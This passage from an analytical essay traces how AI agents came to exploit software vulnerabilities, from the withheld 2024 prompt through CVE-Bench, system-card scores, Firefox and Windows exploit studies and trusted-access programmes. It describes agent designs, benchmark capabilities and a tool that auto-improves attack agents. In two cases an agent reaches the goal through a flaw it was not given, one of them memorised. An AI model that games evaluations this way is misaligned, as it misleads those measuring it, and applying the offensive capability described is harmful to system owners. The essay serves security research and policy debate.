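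The agent starts with an ordinary user's account and tries to gain access to root, the administrator account that controls the whole machine. With GPT-4 Turbo it exploited between 33% and 83% of the test vulnerabilities, depending on the set-up, while professional testers managed 75%. Instructions affected its success rate considerably. High-level hints raised the rate from 66% to 83% in one configuration. Without hints, having the model reflect on its progress raised it from 33% to 66%.

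This capability differs somewhat from the one the Illinois team described. An attacker needs a way into a machine before trying to become root, and each test machine had just one vulnerability. The April agent attacked real web applications from outside. Still, both agents consist of a model in a loop with a terminal, and a competent programmer could have adapted the open code to attack a web server.

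Part of the release is newer than the withheld prompt, since it includes results for Llama 3, which Meta released on 18 April 2024, a week after the exploit paper. The basic idea was older. In 2023 Happe and Cito described wintermute, an agent that ran GPT-3.5 in a loop and occasionally took over a Linux machine by itself. The same year another group described PentestGPT, in which GPT-4 proposed the steps and a person carried them out. According to Happe and colleagues, it broke into 6 of 10 test machines. So an attacker in April 2024 already had published designs to copy, though perhaps none that had done exactly what the agent of Fang et al. did.

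### CVE-Bench

In March 2025 the Illinois group published work much closer to what they had withheld. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 40 vulnerabilities in web applications, and the team released its data and code. The team included Fang, Gupta and Kang, three of the exploit paper's four authors.

The vulnerabilities all entered the public catalogue between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and have severity scores of at least 9 out of 10. Each application is packaged in containers so that other researchers can run the same vulnerable website on their own machines. The team also wrote a reference exploit for each vulnerability to prove that an attack was possible. Setting up an application and reproducing its exploit typically took 5 to 24 hours. In April 2024 the group had assumed half an hour of expert time per exploit, which now looks low, although that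 figure did not include building the target.

Researchers can run an agent with the public description of the vulnerability (the one-day setting) or without it (the zero-day setting). Either way, the agent can aim for any of eight outcomes, such as logging in as the administrator, reading a secret database table or making the site stop responding. A program then checks whether it achieved one. In the 2024 experiment, the team judged success by hand.

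The group's ethical reasoning had also changed. In their impact statement, Zhu and colleagues point out that the vulnerabilities and exploits were already public, and say that the benchmark will help people understand what agents can do. They invite others to add new vulnerabilities and attack methods, and ask for responsible use. They mention no request from OpenAI. They refer readers to an appendix for the configurations and prompts of the three agents they tested, including T-Agent, an improved version of the multi-agent system whose code and prompts they had withheld in 2024.

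The statement does not explain the change. One likely reason is that a benchmark is of little use if others can't run it. Another is that attack agents were so common by 2025 that one more would make little difference.

Zhu and colleagues report the best result in the one-day setting with five attempts as 13% in their introduction (presumably 5 of 40, or 12.5%) but as 25% in their results section, where 13% is the zero-day figure. Even 25% is far below the 87% of April 2024, but almost everything about the test was different, so the drop doesn't mean that agents had got worse.

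The vulnerabilities were new, and the model was GPT-4o instead of GPT-4. The agents were limited to 30 steps, while the April runs averaged 24.3, so some of the April runs probably went past 30. The April agent could also search the web, where Rohlf found public exploits for most of its targets. The higher severity scores explain less than they seem to, because a critical rating partly reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit.

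The automatic checks were also imperfect. Zhu and colleagues describe a run in which an agent received the description of one flaw but logged in as the administrator through a different, easier one, which still counted as a success. They did not report running the April agent, with its withheld prompt, on the new benchmark, which would have been the most informative comparison.

### OpenAI's use of the benchmark

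OpenAI had asked the group not to publish its prompt, but later used the group's public benchmark to measure its own models. It reports the results in system cards, the safety reports it publishes alongside new models. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) gives that model a score of 90%, up from 87% for its predecessor.

| Test | Model | Vulnerabilities | Description provided | Measure | Score |
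|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit paper, April 2024 | GPT-4 | 15, chosen by the team | Yes | Success in any of five attempts | 87% |
| Exploit paper, April 2024 | GPT-4 | The same 15 | No | Success in any of five attempts | 7% |
| Zhu and colleagues, March 2025 | GPT-4o | CVE-Bench, 40 | Yes | Success in any of five attempts | 13% or 25% |
| Zhu and colleagues, March 2025 | GPT-4o | CVE-Bench, 40 | No | Success in any of five attempts | 13% |
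| OpenAI, February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | CVE-Bench 1.0, 34 of 40 | No | Single attempts, over three runs | 90% |

OpenAI chose the harder setting, in which the model got no description of the flaw and could not see the application's source code. The measure was also stricter, since one success in five attempts would not earn full credit. However, OpenAI left out six tasks because it had trouble moving them to its own systems. If the model had failed all six, its score would still be above 75%.

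Memorization may have helped, because the vulnerabilities date from mid-2024 and a 2026 model's training data probably included descriptions of them and exploits for some. On another benchmark, OpenAI later found that its GPT-6 Astra model, after failing to exploit the flaw it had been given, used a different one it had memorized from a later CVE entry.

OpenAI reported only slightly higher scores for the later models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on the same 34 tasks. The GPT-5.6 card seems to be the newest to include CVE-Bench. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI says it has retired the benchmark as saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to tell models apart.

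### The prompt or the model

Most of the rise from 13% to 90% probably came from better models. OpenAI used the benchmark's zero-day prompt, which it calls a general description of the task. It may have added its own instructions, but nothing in its account suggests that the result depended on a secret prompt. The 2024 experiment also suggested that the model mattered, since nine other models ran in the same agent as GPT-4 and exploited nothing.

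A more direct test keeps the model fixed and changes the agent around it. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this automatically. After each failed attack, a model diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the agent's instructions, its stock of techniques and the way it handles output. For a fair comparison, Fan and colleagues gave the original agent the same number of tries, 16 on every target.

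On version 2.1 of CVE-Bench, rewriting the agent added between 5 and 17.5 percentage points to the scores of four openly available models. The best result was 45% in the one-day setting, with the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Changing the model had about as large an effect. T-Agent, with its design unchanged, scored 20% with the weakest of the four models and 37.5% with the strongest. An agent's design can sometimes matter a great deal, as on a different benchmark where rewriting raised one model's score by 39 points. But no redesign brought these models near 90% on CVE-Bench.

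Fan and colleagues also released their system. An attacker who can't write a good prompt can now have a model write, test and improve one.

### Exploits for harder software

CVE-Bench covers only web applications, which OpenAI's own experts considered relatively straightforward targets. Two studies from 2026 used much harder ones.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether models could turn a security patch into an attack in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. ("N-day" means the same as "one-day" here.) They used 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. The model received the code changes and versions of the program from before and after the fix. It had a terminal and a text editor but no internet access, so it could not have looked up an exploit during the test, as Rohlf suspected GPT-4 had done.

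Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, built its first working exploit in just under an hour and all 8 in about 12 hours. Each exploit ran code chosen by the attacker. The test used the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's other defences, so these were not complete attacks on Firefox users. Opus 4.8, a public model that Anthropic tested with its safeguards off, built two. Two older models built one each, and the other two built none. All six models worked under the same conditions, so the gap between them is good evidence of a difference in their abilities.

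Xiao and colleagues then gave the models 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Only Mythos Preview built exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. It built 8, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

The second, larger study, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), has 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The agent gets a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must use them to run unauthorised code. A second agent reviews each success and rejects shortcuts, including copies of a known public exploit.

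With standard defences off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%). Turning the defences on reduced the success rates substantially but not to zero. Here too, the results depended mostly on the model. Wang and colleagues ran Mythos Preview and three other models in the same agent program, Claude Code, and the other three solved 15, 7 and 4 tasks.

By September, models had improved again. In an internal test, OpenAI's experts gave GPT-6 Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and some standard tools, but deliberately offered no ideas of their own. The model found new vulnerabilities and built a working attack within 29 hours. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release, which had stronger defences. OpenAI describes the human input as minimal apart from "an initial prompt stating the goal".

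### From withheld prompts to restricted models

Hiding prompts can't do much if a plain statement of the goal is enough. AI companies now restrict the models. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI launched a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Anyone with an account could use the model's security abilities by default, but OpenAI monitored for misuse and sent some risky requests to a weaker model. People who often made high-risk requests had to verify their identity to keep full access.

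By May 2026 OpenAI was offering three versions of GPT-5.5: the default, one for members of the programme, and a dedicated security model. Positive Technologies' *OpenAI released a comparison of GPT‑5.5 model versions for cybersecurity tasks* (2026) describes how OpenAI compared them by giving them the same prompts. Responses ranged from refusal to a working proof of concept built from a CVE number and a researcher's description.

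Adams reported that Kang had proposed a similar split between a public and an authorised model in May 2024. OpenAI's first version of trusted access was looser, because ordinary users could use the abilities unless their behaviour raised concern. Later launches were closer to Kang's idea. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. For Astra, OpenAI planned to give the most advanced security abilities to a group of testers before extending them to defenders.

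Trusted access programmes can also help outside researchers. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments under them with the safeguards off, whereas Kang had worried in 2024 that the team could be banned for its work. The researchers still need the companies' permission, though, and several of the study's authors work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

More importantly, a company can restrict only the models it controls. The four models that Fan and colleagues tested are openly available, and with T-Agent they did about as well on CVE-Bench as GPT-4o had in 2025, or better. The benchmark versions differ, so the comparison is rough. Openly available models are weaker than the restricted ones, but an attacker who wants to do roughly what the 2024 agent did no longer needs OpenAI's models.

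### A different kind of secret

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

The case for secrecy is much stronger here than it was in 2024. The methods are new, so an attacker can't look up the weaknesses, and the owners of affected systems need time to move to newer standards that the findings don't affect. In 2024 the flaws were already public, and the prompt only helped to automate attacks on them.

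Anthropic had been more open in July, when the stakes were lower. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes in detail two new attacks that affected no system in use, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a weakened form of a common cipher.

### Delay and friction

The best argument for withholding the prompt is that it may have delayed others, mainly people who couldn't write their own. Even a few months' delay would have given OpenAI time to improve its monitoring and companies time to speed up their patching.

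Unskilled attackers do seem to gain a lot from such help. OpenAI reports that the security firm Irregular tested GPT-5.5 and found that it gave significant help to novice and moderately skilled operators. But that help came from the model, so the finding is only weak evidence that a page or two of instructions for GPT-4 would have mattered to novices.

One argument against withholding the prompt is that it can't have kept the capability from others for long. Within a year the same group had released a benchmark and referred readers to the prompts of more elaborate agents, and within two years OpenAI's models could attack similar software without a description of the flaw. The prompt was also written for a model that soon became obsolete. Withholding it also kept outsiders from properly repeating the original experiment, which remained a problem even as the prompt became less useful to attackers.

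Nobody knows how many people would have used the prompt, because attackers rarely explain how they chose their tools, so neither side can quantify its case. Happe and colleagues knew of criminals selling chatbots for writing scams and malware, but of none selling an autonomous attack agent. The lack of known sales could mean that secrecy worked, that the agents weren't yet good enough or that criminals had easier methods.

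An experiment in 2024 could have narrowed the uncertainty. Researchers could have given GPT-4 and a set of test websites to two groups of novices, given the prompt to only one group, and compared how many attacks each completed in a week. OpenAI could also have searched its usage records for people building similar agents before and after the paper came out. Neither OpenAI nor the Illinois team seems to have published such an experiment or search.
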